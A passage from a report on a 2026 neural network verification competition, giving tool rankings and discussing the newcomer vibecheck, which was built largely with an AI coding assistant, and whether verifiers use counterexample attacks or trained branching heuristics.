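| NNV | 5 | 796.4 (50%) | 5 | 1,149.5 (48%) |
| CORA | 4 | 987.2 (62%) | 6 | 1,055.5 (44%) |
| Bright | – | – | 7 | 1,000.5 (42%) |
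| n2v | – | – | 8 | 984.5 (41%) |
| SuperSimple | – | – | 9 | 665.3 (28%) |
| ACT | – | – | 10 | 650.3 (27%) |
| nnenum | 6 | 740.3 (46%) | 11 | 489.3 (20%) |
| SobolBox | 7 | 593.3 (37%) | 12 | 450.8 (19%) |
| Agate | – | – | 13 | 0 |

α,β-CROWN also won in 2024. In 2026 it answered 3,164 of the 3,373 queries in the regular track, and it won the extended track with the maximum of 600 points, ahead of vibecheck with 574 and PyRAT with 478.

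The percentages measure progress only roughly, because the benchmarks changed and a stronger rival lowers everyone else's score. NeuralSAT's score, for example, fell from 89 to 72 percent, even though both competition reports list the same version of its code. Its count of incorrect results or missing counterexamples rose from 5 to 94. If the listed version is right, the new queries and stricter checks revealed weaknesses that the tool already had.

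The newcomer vibecheck came within 3 percent of the winner's score. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's AI coding assistant. It combines bound propagation, zonotopes, MILP solving and branch and bound on a GPU. It answered 3,108 queries, 56 fewer than α,β-CROWN, and the organisers recorded no incorrect result. This is encouraging for a tool written largely by a language model, but the organisers can detect a false proof only when someone finds a counterexample.

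### Attacks and trained choosers in the 2026 tools

Six of the thirteen tool descriptions (NNV, n2v, SuperSimple, ACT, SobolBox and Agate) mention a search for counterexamples separate from the proof. The descriptions of the four highest-ranked tools don't mention an attack.

The leading verifiers may still use an attack. Kaulen, König and Hoos report that α,β-CROWN starts with one, and NeuralSAT did so in the Oliva experiments. The descriptions may leave this out because they are only a paragraph or two long, or because the developers consider an initial attack too ordinary to mention.

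None of the thirteen descriptions mentions a trained model for choosing neurons either. This too could be because the descriptions are short, but a trained model would be a distinctive feature, so probably few of these tools use one.

The variety of networks is a more likely obstacle to using a trained chooser than training time alone. The competition does not count preparation time, and teams had weeks between the benchmark proposals and the final runs. But the regular track contained 467 networks, including transformers and controllers, and Lu and Kumar's model lost its advantage when they moved it from photographs to digits. A trained chooser's running time also matters more in a GPU verifier, and Filtered Smart Branching already achieves much of the gain without training.

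This may change. NeuralSAT's entry in the 2026 report cites its developers' paper *Verifying neural networks with reinforcement learning*, accepted for NeurIPS 2026. The listed code dates from 2025 or earlier, so the competition entry probably did not include that work. Bright's developers designed it so that researchers can easily add their own splitting rules, which would let them compare trained and hand-made choosers directly inside the same GPU verifier.
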